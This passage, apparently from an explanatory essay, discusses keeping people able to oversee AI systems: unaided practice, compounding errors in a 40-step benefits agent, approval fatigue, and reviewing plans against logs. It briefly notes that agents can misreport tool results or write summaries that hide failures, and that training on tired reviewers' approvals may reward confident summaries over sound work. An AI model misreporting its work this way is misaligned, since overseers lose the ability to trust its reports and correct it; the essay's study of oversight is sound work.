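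Finally, staff need to stay able to do the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided practice, building on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare moments when they must take over. In the tutoring experiments, students who had relied on being given answers did worse alone, while tutors that gave hints avoided that harm. None of the trials described here tested whether a day a month without AI keeps a caseworker or targeting officer competent. The practice would reduce output, but it would also show managers whether the office could still function if the system failed.

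### Why many-step systems are harder to review

All these safeguards become harder to apply when the system is an agent. Suppose the benefits office replaces its drafting tool with an agent that finds payslips, reads them, calculates income, applies the rules and writes the letter. If the job takes 40 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of error, about 33% of cases (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) will contain at least one mistake. If the agent misreads a payslip, the letter may still look consistent, because every later step builds on that error.

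Asking the caseworker to approve every step would not solve this. Even at 15 seconds each, 40 approvals would take ten minutes, and he has only seven and a half minutes for the whole file. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Reviewers must also keep track of the agent's goal, what it has already done and what its next action might affect, often while doing their own work.

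Reviewing the plan first is quicker, but the agent may not follow it. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, the draft always matched the plan, so a reviewer who found the error in one could trace it to the other. Real agents can choose the wrong tool, misreport what a tool returned or write a summary that hides a failure. A reviewer then has to compare the summary with the log of what the agent did, and the log may be too long and technical to read.

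Poor review could make later systems harder to oversee. Developers sometimes use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training may favour such summaries whether or not the work behind them is sound. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as possible but don't show that it has happened.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as the work proceeds. That distinction seems fair, although better tools could reduce the burden. Software can check facts that need no judgement, such as whether the dates on the payslips match the claim. The agent can also group related steps for a single review and stop before any action that is hard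 to undo. In the benefits office, it could gather documents and draft letters without interruption, but a caseworker would have to open the payslips before it stopped a payment. This is a sensible way to use caseworkers' limited attention, but it is still only a recommendation, and an office would need to test it with planted errors before relying on it.
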